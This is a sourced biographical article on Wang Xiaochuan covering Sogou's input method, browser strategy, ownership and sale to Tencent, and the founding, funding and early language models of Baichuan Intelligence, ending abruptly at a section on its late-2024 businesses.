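# Wang Xiaochuan: from Tsinghua and Sogou to Baichuan Intelligence

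## Tsinghua, Sohu and the making of Sogou's products, 1996–2010

Wang Xiaochuan (王小川, born in Chengdu in October 1978) is a Chinese computer scientist and entrepreneur. He led Sogou, a Beijing search and input-software company, until 2021. He now runs Baichuan Intelligence, an AI company he founded in April 2023 and later turned towards medicine.

Sogou developed within Sohu, a Beijing web portal. Charles Zhang, who had a physics doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Sohu in 1996 and listed it on Nasdaq in 2000. A portal gathered news, entertainment and community pages at one address and sold advertising beside them. Search was one of many services. *Sohu.com Announces Appointment of New Board and Audit Committee Member*, a press release from about 2007, listed the company's search engine alongside its main portal and an online club for school and university alumni.

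Sogou made its name with an input method, a program for typing the thousands of Chinese characters on a keyboard of letters. The user types the sound of a word in Latin letters, a spelling called pinyin, and the program offers matching characters. Many characters share one spelling (the letters "shi" fit dozens of them), so the program predicts which ones the user wants from a stored list of words and how common each word is. A new singer's name appears at once if it is already in the list; otherwise, the user has to pick it out character by character.

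### Training

*China leads global net revolution*, a China Daily profile (Wang Keju, 2018), traces Wang Xiaochuan's interest in computers to 1985, when he saw one running a simple shooting game at his primary school. He later learned Logo, a programming language for children, and won prizes with it.

In 1994, while at secondary school in Chengdu, he wrote a program that proved theorems in elementary geometry using Wu's elimination method. The method assigns coordinates to the points of a figure, which turns the theorem's assumptions and conclusion into polynomial equations. The program then arranges the assumptions so that each equation introduces one new unknown, and divides the conclusion by them in turn. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

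His official biographies may overstate what this program achieved. The Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference of political and business leaders, credits him in *WANG Xiaochuan* (2017) with completing "all" proofs of elementary geometry on a microcomputer for the first time. Future Forum's *Xiaochuan WANG* more modestly credits him with the first proof of elementary geometric propositions on such a machine. "All" is hard to defend, because the method's inventor, Wu Wen-tsün, confined it in *初等几何判定问题与机械化证明* (1977) to theorems that do not depend on whether one point lies between two others. Wang Xiaochuan was also not the first to run the method on a computer. Dongming Wang's *On Wu's Method for Proving Constructive Geometric Theorems* (1989) had already reported software that proved more than a hundred non-trivial theorems. Wang Xiaochuan may have been the first to run the method on a microcomputer,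 and the program was still a serious piece of work for a boy of fifteen or sixteen.

In 1996 Wang won a gold medal at the eighth International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. The Olympiad awards several golds each year, so the medal placed him in the top group. According to Boao Forum for Asia's *WANG Xiaochuan* (2016), 222 contestants from 56 countries and regions took part. Tsinghua University in Beijing admitted him to its computer science department that autumn by special selection. He later coached China's national Olympiad team.

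Accounts of his degrees conflict. *Alumni Express* (2015), a newsletter for graduates from the Tsinghua University Department of Computer Science and Technology, gives dates for three of them: a bachelor's in 2000, a master's in 2003 and an executive MBA from the university's School of Economics and Management in 2010. Sogou's *F-1* (2017), which registered its shares for sale in the United States, lists the same three. It uses "Dr." for Charles Zhang and the operating chief, Liyun Ru, who both have doctorates, but "Mr." for Wang, and a company selling shares has little reason to leave out its chief executive's doctorate.

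Wang's bachelor's, master's and executive MBA are well supported. Some later profiles, including Tech Buzz China's *WANG Xiaochuan (王小川)* (2026), also list a doctorate, which is not. He could have earned it after the October 2017 filing, but the Future Forum biography, which covers prizes he won in 2018, lists only the other three degrees.

### From ChinaRen to Sohu

A profile published by the portal Sina in August 2014, and reprinted by Tsinghua University's Department of Computer Science and Technology, describes Wang's early career in detail. It is friendly and relies heavily on his own memory. By its account, he began badly at university, playing computer games until he ranked near the bottom of a class of about thirty. He then gave away his game account, started preparing for classes and attending them, and took a part-time job.

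The job was at ChinaRen, a start-up that ran a community site for young people. Its founder, Chen Yizhou, was looking for technically strong students at Tsinghua, and Wang joined as a part-time technical manager. In 1999 he helped build ChinaRen's alumni directory. He had meant to study abroad, at a university such as Princeton, but the department shortened its degree from five years to four, which left him about a year to apply. For a while he pursued both the job and the applications. The job went better than the applications, and he remembered sleeping four hours a night.

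Wang was a student employee at ChinaRen when Sohu bought the company in September 2000. He stayed on while he finished his master's degree and joined Sohu full-time in 2003. Zhang assigned him to build a search engine.

Wang set up a research and development centre and staffed it largely from Tsinghua. Sohu's offices stood at the south-eastern corner of the campus, and he hired students from his old department as well as medallists from the informatics Olympiads. Three Tsinghua graduates among the early recruits, Hongtao Yang (who joined in 2003), Liyun Ru and Tao Hong (who both joined in 2005), were still senior managers when Sogou named them to investors in 2017. Some of Wang's Sogou colleagues later followed him to Baichuan.

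The team launched Sogou search on 3 August 2004. The name means "search dog", a companion to Sohu's "search fox". In March 2007 the company and Wang's old department opened a joint laboratory for search technology. Researchers there worked with Sogou's engineers on models of how people click on results and on ways to recognise spam pages, both of which a search engine needs to rank pages well.

Sohu promoted Wang quickly. He became its youngest vice-president at 27, so the appointment came between October 2005 and October 2006. Sogou lists him as senior vice-president from 2008 to 2010 and chief technology officer from 2009 to 2010. According to profiles, he was 31 when he became chief technology officer, so that appointment probably came in the last three months of 2009. Sohu gave him the senior vice-president and chief technology officer titles in the same period that he lost control of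 search.

### The input method

Sogou released its input method in 2006. Its advantage was a vocabulary drawn from Sogou's search engine, which continually crawled the web to index it and so collected the expressions people were writing, including new names and slang. Sogou told investors in 2017 that the phrases captured by search kept the input method's vocabulary current, which made its predictions quicker and more accurate.

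Wang had found a use for search technology that did not depend on beating Baidu, the market leader. Sogou's software could collect the language of the web well even if its search results were worse than Baidu's and few people chose to search with it.

In June 2017 the product had 283 million daily users on phones and 88 million on personal computers, and the market researcher iResearch ranked it as the largest Chinese input software on both. Those counts date from eleven years after the launch, well into the smartphone era, so they don't show how quickly the program came to lead the desktop market before 2010.

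Competitors' behavior is better evidence for the early years. Soon after the launch, Ding Lei, founder of the internet company NetEase, asked to meet Wang in Beijing and told him that Sohu, unlike NetEase, was short of money. Wang turned him down and later said he simply liked working on Sogou.

In April 2007 Google released its own pinyin input method, and Sohu demanded that Google withdraw it, alleging that Google had copied parts of Sogou's word data. The evidence was an error that the two programs shared. Typing "pinggong" into either one produced the name of the comedian Feng Gong, which is spelled differently in pinyin. The error probably arose because the character for Feng has a rare second reading, "ping". Two teams working separately would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake. Three days after Sohu's demand, a Google spokesman conceded that the program had drawn on data from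 outside Google.

### The browser, and the quarrel over it

A popular input method did little for Sogou's search engine by itself, because it worked inside other companies' programs. Someone using Internet Explorer could type a query with Sogou's software and then send it to whatever search engine the browser offered, which was often Baidu. Search was also Sogou's main source of income, and in 2016 search and related advertising still brought in 90.4 percent of its revenue.

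Wang concluded in 2008 that he needed a browser as the bridge, and that without one Sogou search had no chance at all. The press came to know the scheme as the "three-stage rocket":

1. The input method put Sogou's software on the user's computer and gave the company a way to promote other products.
2. Some of those users would install the Sogou browser.
3. The browser would send their queries to Sogou search, which could show them advertisements.

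The scheme lost people at every stage. An input-method user had to want a new browser, keep it, and leave its search setting unchanged. Microsoft supplied Internet Explorer with Windows, so most people already had a browser. Qihoo 360, a Chinese maker of free security software, started work on its own browser the same year, which worried Wang a good deal.

Zhang did not believe in the browser project. According to Wang's profile, Zhang asked why a browser should rescue Sogou when Internet Explorer's huge share had failed to lift Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The wording cannot be exact for 2008, since Microsoft introduced the Bing name only in 2009, but the objection is reasonable. Wang was betting that a browser could still bring users to a small search engine that started with almost none. Sohu also had little need for the project. Its games business was earning well, it was sponsoring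 the Beijing Olympics, and a browser did not fit the plan that had produced those successes.

Zhang removed Wang as head of search over the disagreement and gave the business to another manager, whom Wang had recommended to the company. Zhang then asked Wang what else he would like to do. Many colleagues expected Wang to resign. Lin Fan, who had worked on Sogou since 2003, recalled that the team felt for the first time that the company belonged to the boss and not to them.

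Wang stayed and built the browser without approval. He borrowed people from several teams to work on it while running a project that Sohu did want, for sending video between users' computers. He stayed partly because, if he left to start a company, he would have a browser but no input method to spread it and no search engine to profit from it. Baidu approached him from about 2009 and considered him for chief technology officer. He said he could not abandon his colleagues and suggested that Baidu buy all of Sogou.

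Sohu released the first official version of the browser in December 2008. Zhang did not shut the project down, but it got little support for about a year and a half. Wang later thought his main failing was that he had never properly won his employer's agreement.

Google withdrew its search service from mainland China in early 2010, which gave Wang an opening. Sohu returned its attention to search and found that Sogou's traffic had stalled. Wang pushed the browser hard, and according to his profile, searches rose linearly with browser use. Zhou Hongyi, the head of Qihoo 360, also told Zhang that the browser would help Sogou, and Zhang began to take notice. Zhou had his own motive, since he wanted to invest.

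It is unclear how much of that rise came from the browser. The profile has no figures for it, and Google's departure had left many Chinese users looking for another search engine at the time. The mechanism is plausible, and Sogou later told investors that a good part of the search traffic it did not have to buy came from the input method. By 2017, though, that traffic could come through a search function inside the input method, without the browser. The browser never became a leader, and in November 2019 it ranked seventh in China with 1.6 percent of desktop use.

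In 2010 search was the weakest part of Sogou's strategy. Six years after its launch, Sogou search took less than 1 percent of Chinese search revenue, and the input method, despite its many users, had no comparable business of its own. Sohu made Sogou a separate company in August 2010, with Wang as chief executive. By June 2017 the search engine had become a real competitor, with 16.9 percent of mobile queries, but this was after Tencent had added its own search business to Sogou and steered its users there.

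## Who owned Sogou, its stock-market listing and its sale to Tencent, 2010–2021

Wang was Sogou's chief executive for eleven years, but his stake was below 6 percent in every filing that gives it. Sohu controlled the company until 2021, although Tencent, which runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat, held more shares than Sohu from 2013. Tencent eventually bought the rest.

### Alibaba's investment

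By the usual account, Wang flew to see Jack Ma, founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and persuaded him to invest, and in return Sohu agreed to make Sogou a separate company. The filings fit this story but don't mention a meeting. Sogou said in its 2017 prospectus that Sohu had owned the whole business until October 2010. That month Sohu moved its remaining search staff and operations into Sogou to prepare for a sale of shares. Sogou then issued 38.4 million preferred shares to Photon, Charles Zhang's personal investment vehicle, 24 million to Alibaba, and 14.4 million to an investor called China Web.

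According to press reports at the time, Alibaba paid US$15 million for 10 percent of Sogou, which works out at 62.5 cents a share. In January 2013 Sogou granted Wang options to buy shares at the same price, which supports the figure.

Alibaba held its stake in Sogou for less than two years. Sohu bought back Alibaba's 24 million shares in June 2012, but the prospectus's account of the purchase doesn't give the price. By 2017 an Alibaba subsidiary ran the search engine ShenMa, which Sogou named alongside Baidu as its main competition.

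### Tencent and Soso

Tencent's own search engine, Soso, had also failed to catch Baidu. Tencent had a competitor for a stake in Sogou: Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360, who had wanted to invest since about 2010. In September 2013 Tencent paid Sogou US$448.0 million in cash and handed over Soso's search business and some other assets. In return, Tencent received 144.8 million new shares, a 36.5 percent stake according to the financial news service Yicai Global.

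Sogou paid its earlier investors US$448.0 million in total, equal to all the cash Tencent had invested. That month it paid its three preferred shareholders a special dividend of US$300.9 million. It then bought back shares from China Web for US$47.3 million in March 2014, and from Sohu and Photon for US$99.8 million in September 2015. Together, the dividend and buybacks came to US$10 for each share bought back. Sohu received US$240 million for 24 million shares, the same number it had bought from Alibaba fifteen months before the Tencent deal.

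Sogou gained Soso and access to Tencent's users. Tencent made Sogou the default search engine in its mobile browser and on its portal, qq.com. From 2014 it also let Sogou search the articles that companies and writers publish through WeChat. In 2017 no other general search engine had access to all of these articles. Tencent's sites and apps supplied 38.2 percent of Sogou's search traffic in June 2017, and Sogou warned investors that its business would suffer if Tencent ended or reduced this cooperation.

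Sohu kept control because more than half of Tencent's new shares carried no votes. Wang, four other managers and Zhang's investment vehicle also signed an agreement to vote for Sohu's board candidates, so Wang couldn't vote his own shares against them.

On paper, Wang owned 10 percent of Beijing Sogou Information Service, the Chinese company that held some of Sogou's operating licences. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so Sogou's parent, which Sohu had registered in the Cayman Islands, controlled the licence holder through contracts. A Sogou subsidiary had lent Wang the money for his stake, and he could repay the loan only by transferring the stake to that subsidiary. He had also signed away the stake's voting rights, so it gave him no independent power.

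### The New York listing

Sogou listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 9 November 2017. It sold 45 million American depositary shares, each representing one ordinary share, at US$13 each, for a total of US$585 million (Sogou, 2017). The price was at the top of the expected range and valued the company at US$5.096 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Search Engine Sogou Will List on NYSE Priced at USD13*. The underwriters bought another 5.6 million shares later that month, which took the total to about US$658 million before fees (Sogou, 2017).

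The listing brought in public shareholders but gave them almost no voting power. Sogou created two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public bought and Wang held, carried one vote each, while Class B shares, which only Sohu and Tencent could hold, carried ten.

| Date and event | Price | Sohu | Tencent | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010: Alibaba invests | US$15 million for 10% | In control | None | – |
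| June 2012: Sohu buys Alibaba's shares | – | In control | None | – |
| September 2013: Tencent invests | US$448.0 million and Soso, for 36.5% | In control | 36.5% of shares, over half of them non-voting | – |
| November 2017: New York listing | US$13 a share | 37.8% of shares, 43.9% of votes | 43.7% of shares, about 52% of votes | 5.5% of shares, about 0.7% of votes |
| September 2020: sale agreement | US$9 a share | 33.9% of shares, 44.1% of votes | 39.3% of shares, 52.4% of votes | 5.5% of shares, 0.7% of votes |

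*A dash means that the filings and reports used here give no figure. For 2017, the shareholdings are those just before the listing and the votes those after it.*

Tencent now had a majority of the votes, but Sohu still controlled Sogou under a voting agreement between the two shareholders. For three years after the listing, Sohu would choose four of Sogou's seven directors and Tencent would choose two, with the last seat going to the chief executive. Tencent promised to vote 45.6 million of its Class B shares in support of this arrangement. Together with the 43.9 percent reported in Sohu's *Schedule 13G Amendment No. 1*, those shares gave Sohu nearly 60 percent of the votes in a board election.

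Wang had a seat on the board because of his job, and the board could dismiss him from that job. The agreement also let either Sohu or Tencent veto a merger or a change in Sogou's main business, as long as it held at least 15 percent of the shares, but gave Wang no such veto.

Wang had a financial reason to list Sogou and stay with the company. His 2013 options covered 7.2 million shares, which would vest in five instalments, the first after the listing and the last on its fourth anniversary. His cash pay for 2016 was about US$984,000, most of it bonuses.

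### Search advertising and the cost of traffic

Sogou's advertisers bid for places beside the results of particular searches and usually paid only when someone clicked. Between 2014 and 2016, Sogou's revenue rose from US$386.4 million to US$660.4 million, and it went from a net loss of US$26.8 million to a profit of US$56.1 million. In 2018 it had revenue of about US$1.1 billion and net profit of about US$98 million.

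To get those clicks, Sogou had to buy much of its traffic. It paid other companies a fixed rate or a share of the advertising revenue to send it their users' searches, and these payments were its largest direct cost. The move to smartphones made the problem worse because many people searched through whatever browser came with the phone, so Sogou had to pay manufacturers for a place in it. Sogou's own input method and browser brought in searches more cheaply, but not enough of them.

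The effect shows in the gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. Duff & Phelps' *Fairness Analysis Presented to the Special Committee of Independent Directors* (2020) put the adjusted margin at 64.0 percent in 2015, 43.2 percent in 2019 and 26.3 percent in the first half of 2020. For several years sales grew fast enough to hide the decline. Then revenue fell from US$301.0 million in the fourth quarter of 2019 to US$257.3 million in the first quarter of 2020, and a quarterly profit of US$35.0 million became a loss of US$31.6 million. Sogou finished 2020 with revenue of about US$925 million and a net loss of about US$140 million, of which about US$100 million came in the second half.

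### AI projects

Wang hoped AI would give Sogou an advantage it didn't have to buy. In an interview with TechNode (2018), he said he was "used to going against the wind" and worked best under attack. Sogou argued to investors that search companies were well placed to build AI products because search already required large amounts of data, computing power and engineers who could write ranking algorithms. One of Sogou's aims was to answer questions directly instead of returning a list of links.

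Sogou began working on speech recognition in 2011. It later built a search service that took a query in Chinese, found English pages and translated them. Wang demonstrated spoken translation between Chinese and English at a conference in November 2016, and in 2018 Sogou began selling a pocket translator for travellers. In November 2018, Sogou and the state news agency Xinhua introduced a synthetic news presenter. The software generated video of a figure, modelled on a real presenter, reading whatever text the agency supplied. Wang also arranged for Sogou to give Tsinghua RMB 180 million in 2016 for an institute of intelligent computing.

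These projects attracted attention and improved some of Sogou's products, but the company still earned 91 percent of its revenue from search advertising in 2019.

### The sale to Tencent

On 27 July 2020 Tencent offered US$9 in cash for each Sogou share it did not already own, about US$2.1 billion in all, as Fortune (2020) reported. Sogou had closed at US$5.75 on the last trading day before the offer, so the premium was 56.5 percent. The shares had traded as low as US$2.96 over the previous year.

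Sogou formed a committee of independent directors to consider the offer, and the committee hired the valuation firm Duff & Phelps. The firm valued Sogou at US$6.99 to US$8.63 a share by estimating the worth of its future cash flows and comparing it with similar businesses. Tencent's price was above that range.

The estimate depended heavily on forecasts from Sogou's managers, which Duff & Phelps did not independently verify. The managers expected operating losses through 2022 and roughly break-even in 2023. Sogou's results for late 2020 make that pessimism look reasonable. Wang and other managers also owned shares, which gave them a reason to want a high price.

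The sale's weakness was that nobody else could realistically bid. Tencent could veto a merger with any other buyer, and together with Sohu it held 96.5 percent of the votes. The committee represented public shareholders, but those shareholders could not have outvoted the two companies.

Tencent and Sogou signed the agreement on 29 September 2020. It valued Sogou at about US$3.5 billion, including some US$1.2 billion of cash and short-term investments. Sohu agreed separately to sell Tencent all its Sogou shares. Elegant (2020), in *Two more Chinese tech companies are delisting from U.S. exchanges*, placed the deal among a series of Chinese departures from American exchanges as US–China relations worsened, but Sogou's low share price and growing losses are enough to explain the sale.

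The companies had planned to complete the sale by the end of 2020, but the Chinese antitrust review held them up until the following summer. In early July 2021 China's merger regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, fined Tencent RMB 500,000 (about US$77,000) for failing to report its 2013 investment in Sogou. According to KrASIA, the regulator also found that the investment had not broken antitrust law. It approved the full purchase without conditions on 13 July. Sogou announced on 24 September 2021 that the sale was complete (Fan, 2021, *Sogou finalizes merger with Tencent*), and it left the New York exchange.

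Investors who bought shares at the listing for US$13 and held them until the sale received US$9 a share, a loss of 30.8 percent before any dividends, or about 9 percent a year over nearly four years. Sohu, which had built Sogou and had not paid the listing price for its shares, received US$1.18 billion.

Wang probably received somewhat less than US$200 million from the sale, before taxes and other costs. Wang (2021), in *Schedule 13G*, reported 21,526,400 shares at the end of 2020, worth US$193.7 million at Tencent's price. The filing does not show his final payment, which may have been lower. A trust held 1.44 million of the shares for him, which matches the last instalment of his 2013 options. That instalment was not due until November 2021, and the merger agreement treated restricted shares separately. Without the trust's shares, the total is US$180.8 million. Sogou had also told investors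 in 2017 that Wang could pledge his shares as security for a loan, so a lender may have had a claim on some of the money.

### Wang's departure

Wang stepped down on 15 October 2021, three weeks after the sale closed. All of Sogou's employees joined Tencent, which divided the company's products among its business units but kept the Sogou name for search and the input method. Pandaily's *Following Completion of Merger With Tencent, Wang Xiaochuan Steps Down* reported that Wang agreed to become a consultant at the invitation of Ren Yuxin, Tencent's chief operating officer. Ren had been a director of Sogou when it listed.

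In his farewell letter to staff, Wang wrote that for twenty years the life sciences had been "lingering in my heart and curiosity". He said his next twenty years would mean more if he could help develop life sciences and medicine and contribute to public health. Sogou's investments already reflected this interest. Ge noted in *Sogou founder Wang Xiaochuan steps down as CEO following acquisition by Tencent* that under Wang the company had invested in Chunyu Doctor, an online medical consultation service, and Xiaolu, a service for traditional Chinese medicine. Wang did not name a new company or mention AI in the letter.

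## Founding Baichuan Intelligence: people, money and first models, 2021–2024

Wang left Sogou in October 2021 to work on the life sciences. ChatGPT changed his plans, and in April 2023 he founded Baichuan Intelligence to build general-purpose language models, with medicine as one of several intended uses.

### Medical ventures

Wang began investing in medical businesses before he left Sogou. He put his own money into Xiaolu Zhongyi, an online service for traditional Chinese medicine, according to *百川最后一位联创离职*, a commentary by Baijing Lab (白鲸实验室, 2026) on the news site TMTPost. Doctors use it to keep track of patients, hold follow-up consultations and have medicines delivered. Ge attributed an investment in Xiaolu to Sogou, so Wang and his company may both have held shares. Alibaba's health subsidiary later bought the service. By then it had nearly 60,000 doctors and had treated 7.4 million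 patients since 2015, according to Sinovation Ventures, an early investor.

*Sogou Takes Stake in Online Medical Platform Chunyuyisheng* (Liao, 2020) reports that Sogou took a 6.39 percent stake in Chunyu Doctor, becoming its seventh-largest shareholder.

Wang also backed DeepCare, which applies AI to dentistry. DeepCare claims to serve more than 60 countries, but a company database lists only about four employees. Baijing Lab counts DeepCare and Xiaolu among Wang's less successful ventures, though this is harsh on Xiaolu, which found a large buyer.

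In 2022 Wang and Ru Liyun, Sogou's former chief operating officer, founded a health company called Wuji Zhikang (五季智康, roughly "Five Seasons Smart Health"). TMTPost reported that the company worked on brain health and sleep, and that Wang spent most of his time after Sogou applying mathematical models to problems in the life sciences.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The AI newsletter Turing Post says Wang was awed by the American lead and felt an urgent need to catch up. When he posted on Weibo in February 2023, he already had a new company in mind. Pandaily's *Sogou Founder Builds New Startup to Research Large-scale Model* (2023) quotes his explanation: "Sogou's unfinished mission can finally be achieved now that machines have mastered language." At Sogou he had wanted a search engine that answered questions directly, and ChatGPT came much closer to that than Sogou had.

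### The letter of April 2023

Wang announced Baichuan in an open letter on 10 April 2023. He wrote that friends had encouraged him to create "China's OpenAI" and that engineers from Sogou and elsewhere had asked to join. Baichuan would apply its models to search, education and health care. Two other well-known entrepreneurs, Wang Huiwen of the delivery company Meituan and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had recently announced similar aims (Dou, 2023, *Sogou Founder Sets Up USD50 Million AI Startup*).

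Wang also wrote in the letter that a model with 50 billion parameters was already in training and making "smooth progress", TechNode reported. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. Baichuan followed through in August 2023, when it began testing Baichuan-53B, a 53-billion-parameter model for business customers, according to Li in *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*.

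He also promised the best large model in China by the end of 2023, and there is little sign that Baichuan achieved it. When the company published detailed test results that September, it compared its models with Chinese ones of similar size and left out the largest, such as Baidu's. In May 2024, nearly five months after the deadline, Baichuan said its new model, Baichuan 4, outranked OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba-backed Chinese AI startup Baichuan raises $691M*. Outranking two American models in Chinese does not show that Baichuan 4 was the best model in China.

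Wang gave TMTPost a more detailed timetable. He expected a model in June comparable to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. The model Baichuan released that month was much smaller and weaker. He also expected to need two or three years to catch GPT-4, so if the SuperCLUE result is a fair measure, Baichuan was ahead of schedule on Chinese-language tasks. He promised products for businesses by the end of 2023, and Baichuan had several by December.

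### The co-founders

Baichuan's website has named only Wang as founder, but the company and the press have called at least five other people co-founders.

**Ru Liyun** was the closest to a founder in the ordinary sense. The April 2023 announcement presented him as Wang's partner, and Wang left the business side of Baichuan largely to him.

**Hong Tao**, formerly Sogou's chief marketing officer, joined Baichuan in July 2023, more than three months after its launch. TechNode's *Sougou's former CMO Hong Tao joins ex-coworkers' AI company Baichuan-Inc* (2023) described his new job as turning the language models into a business. According to Tech Buzz China's *HONG Tao (洪涛)* (2026), he had worked at the electronics maker Konka and at Yahoo before Sogou, where he built the systems that promoted its input method, browser and search engine. At Baichuan he quickly assembled a sales team.

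**Jiao Ke**, a Tsinghua graduate, has been listed on LinkedIn as a co-founder since April 2023. Turing Post found this puzzling given the company's own account, but in 2025 DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, also called him a co-founder.

**Chen Weipeng** and **Xie Jian** were on the technical side. The technical report on Baichuan 2, the company's second generation of models, lists both as authors, along with Wang and Ru but not Hong or Jiao.

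Wang, Ru and Hong had been three of the four executives colleagues called Sogou's "Four Heavenly Kings", so Baichuan began with a management team that had worked together for years. It recruited engineers more widely. Yuan's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan AI secures $300 million investment* lists Google, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Microsoft and ByteDance among the core team's former employers. Wang had planned for 50 staff by the end of April 2023. By October the company had more than 170, over 80 percent of them in research and development.

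### The money

Wang and friends in the industry supplied most of the first US$50 million. In October 2023 the company announced a further US$300 million from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and several investment firms. Alibaba and Tencent had both previously invested in Sogou. In *New unicorn is born*, Li relayed reports that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had played a pivotal part, investing through Xiaomi and Shunwei Capital.

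| Date | Round | Amount | Investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Start-up money | US$50 million | Mostly Wang and friends | – |
| October 2023 | Series A1 | US$300 million (about RMB 2.2 billion) | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others | Above US$1 billion |
| July 2024 | Whole Series A, probably including A1 | RMB 5 billion (US$691 million) | The same three companies, state-backed funds and others | About RMB 20 billion (US$2.8 billion) |
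| **Total** | **A1 counted once** | **About US$740 million** | | |

*A dash means that the reports used here give no figure.*

Press reports disagree on whether the RMB 5 billion includes the money from October 2023. Caixin's *Alibaba Backs $2.8 Billion Firm in Third Major AI Deal of 2024* (2024), a Bloomberg story, called it "new financing", and Jiang, in *Chinese AI start-up Baichuan raises US$700 million from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi*, also described a new round. If so, Baichuan had raised about US$1.04 billion in total, and Turing Post puts the total above US$1 billion.

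The lower total is more likely. "A1" usually means the first instalment of a Series A, and an "A3" was already rumoured in October 2023. Pandaily's *Baichuan AI Completes 5 Billion RMB Series A Financing* (2024) gave RMB 5 billion as the total for the Series A and listed the A1 investors as part of the round. ChainCatcher's *AI large model company Baichuan Intelligence has confirmed the completion* (2024) also called RMB 5 billion the "total financing amount". If both are right, the new money in the July announcement was about RMB 2.8 billion.

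The state-backed investors included Shenzhen Capital Group, a venture investor that the Shenzhen government set up in 1999, and AI funds from Beijing and Shanghai. Xu (2024) reported in *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Bags USD690.1 Million in Series A Fundraiser* that the RMB 20 billion valuation applied after the round and that Baichuan planned to start a Series B at the same valuation. According to Jiang, only Moonshot AI, at US$3 billion, had a higher valuation among China's AI start-ups.

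Alibaba was a backer with limited commitment to Baichuan. It also held stakes in Moonshot, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, the three start-ups that the press grouped with Baichuan as China's "AI tigers", and it was developing its own Qwen models. Wang had far more power at Baichuan than at Sogou, where Sohu and Tencent held nearly all the votes. Baijing Lab reports that as Baichuan's chief executive he could veto his co-founders' decisions.

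### The first models

Baichuan released baichuan-7B on 15 June 2023, two months after the letter. It had 7 billion parameters and worked in Chinese and English, and anyone could download it. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua began using it, according to Jiemian News' *Sougou founder Wang Xiaochuan joins large model race*.

An employee told TechNode that the team had begun training this model at Sogou. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Wang had left Sogou well before he founded Baichuan. The employee may have meant that some staff had started work on language models at Sogou before they joined Baichuan.

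A 13-billion-parameter version followed in July, and Baichuan-53B in August. Baichuan kept the largest model private and sold access to it. On 31 August, its models were in the first group to complete the registration China requires before a company offers a chatbot to the public.

Baichuan 2 came out on 6 September 2023, again as a free download, in sizes of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. According to the technical report, *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), the team trained the models on 2.6 trillion tokens from web pages, books, research papers and computer code, about twice as many as their predecessors. The team used 1,024 Nvidia A800 chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export limits.

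Before the main training run, the team trained smaller models of 10 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted a curve to their errors:

L = a × C^b + L∞

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computation used in training, and L∞ is the error that would remain however much computation the team added. The team estimated a, b and L∞ from the small models. The resulting curve closely predicted the final error of both full-size models, so the team knew roughly what an expensive training run would achieve before paying for it.

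To make a chatbot, Baichuan's team trained the finished model further on more than 100,000 examples that people had labelled. The team then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher on a second model, trained to predict which answers people preferred.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tests. C-Eval and MMLU are multiple-choice exams, the first in Chinese and the second in English. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The last column covers questions from China's medical licensing exam.

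| Model (2023) | C-Eval | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 1, 13B | 52.4 | 51.6 | 26.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 |
| Baichuan 2, 7B | 54.0 | 54.2 | 24.5 | 18.3 | 54.9 |
| Baichuan 2, 13B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 52.8 | 17.1 | 61.6 |
| Meta's LLaMA 2, 13B | 35.8 | 55.1 | 28.9 | 15.2 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.1 | 68.5 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4 | 68.4 | 83.9 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 74.6 |

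Baichuan ran most of these tests itself. They show a small model that was good at Chinese. It beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on Chinese exam questions, including medical ones, but was far behind it in programming. According to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Claims Its Product Surpasses Meta's Llama* (2023), Wang went further at the launch and said the 7-billion-parameter model had surpassed the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on mainstream tasks in both Chinese and English. Baichuan's own figures support this for Chinese, but its model scored below LLaMA 2 on MMLU and GSM8K, which are in English.

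Other developers soon overtook Baichuan 2. *BaichuanSEED*, an August 2024 paper on training data, reports that Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 scored 54.7 percent on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 53.1 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. Its mathematics score was slightly higher than that of the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan 2, and its programming score was three times as high.

By September 2023 users had downloaded Baichuan's free models more than 5 million times, and over 200 companies had applied for licences. Its customers included Agricultural Bank of China and the carmaker NIO. TMTPost reported at the launch that Wang planned a model with a trillion parameters by the end of the year and a "super application" in early 2024.

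Neither arrived on time. Baichuan first released Baichuan2-53B, a larger model that it offered commercially, as SiliconANGLE noted. On 30 October it released Baichuan2-192K, a version for long documents. Its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was about 192,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the Baichuan 2 models. Baichuan put that at 350,000 Chinese characters, more than Anthropic's Claude 2 could handle. A business could now give the model an entire contract or annual report. In December Baichuan added a paid service, Baichuan2-Turbo, that searched a customer's documents for relevant passages before answering. The service drew on the kind of work Wang's team had done at Sogou.

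Baichuan released Baichuan 4 on 22 May 2024, together with its first consumer assistant, Baixiaoying. The company said the model's general abilities had improved by more than 10 percent over the previous version. Baixiaoying could break a question into several searches and combine the results. It was the closest the company had come to the promised super application, but Pandaily called it a transitional product for a company whose real interest was medicine.

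### Lines of business by late 2024

Wang's strategy was to build a "super model" and a "super application" at the same time. Baichuan released 12 models in its first fifteen months, including Baichuan-NPC, and by late 2024 it was running several businesses.

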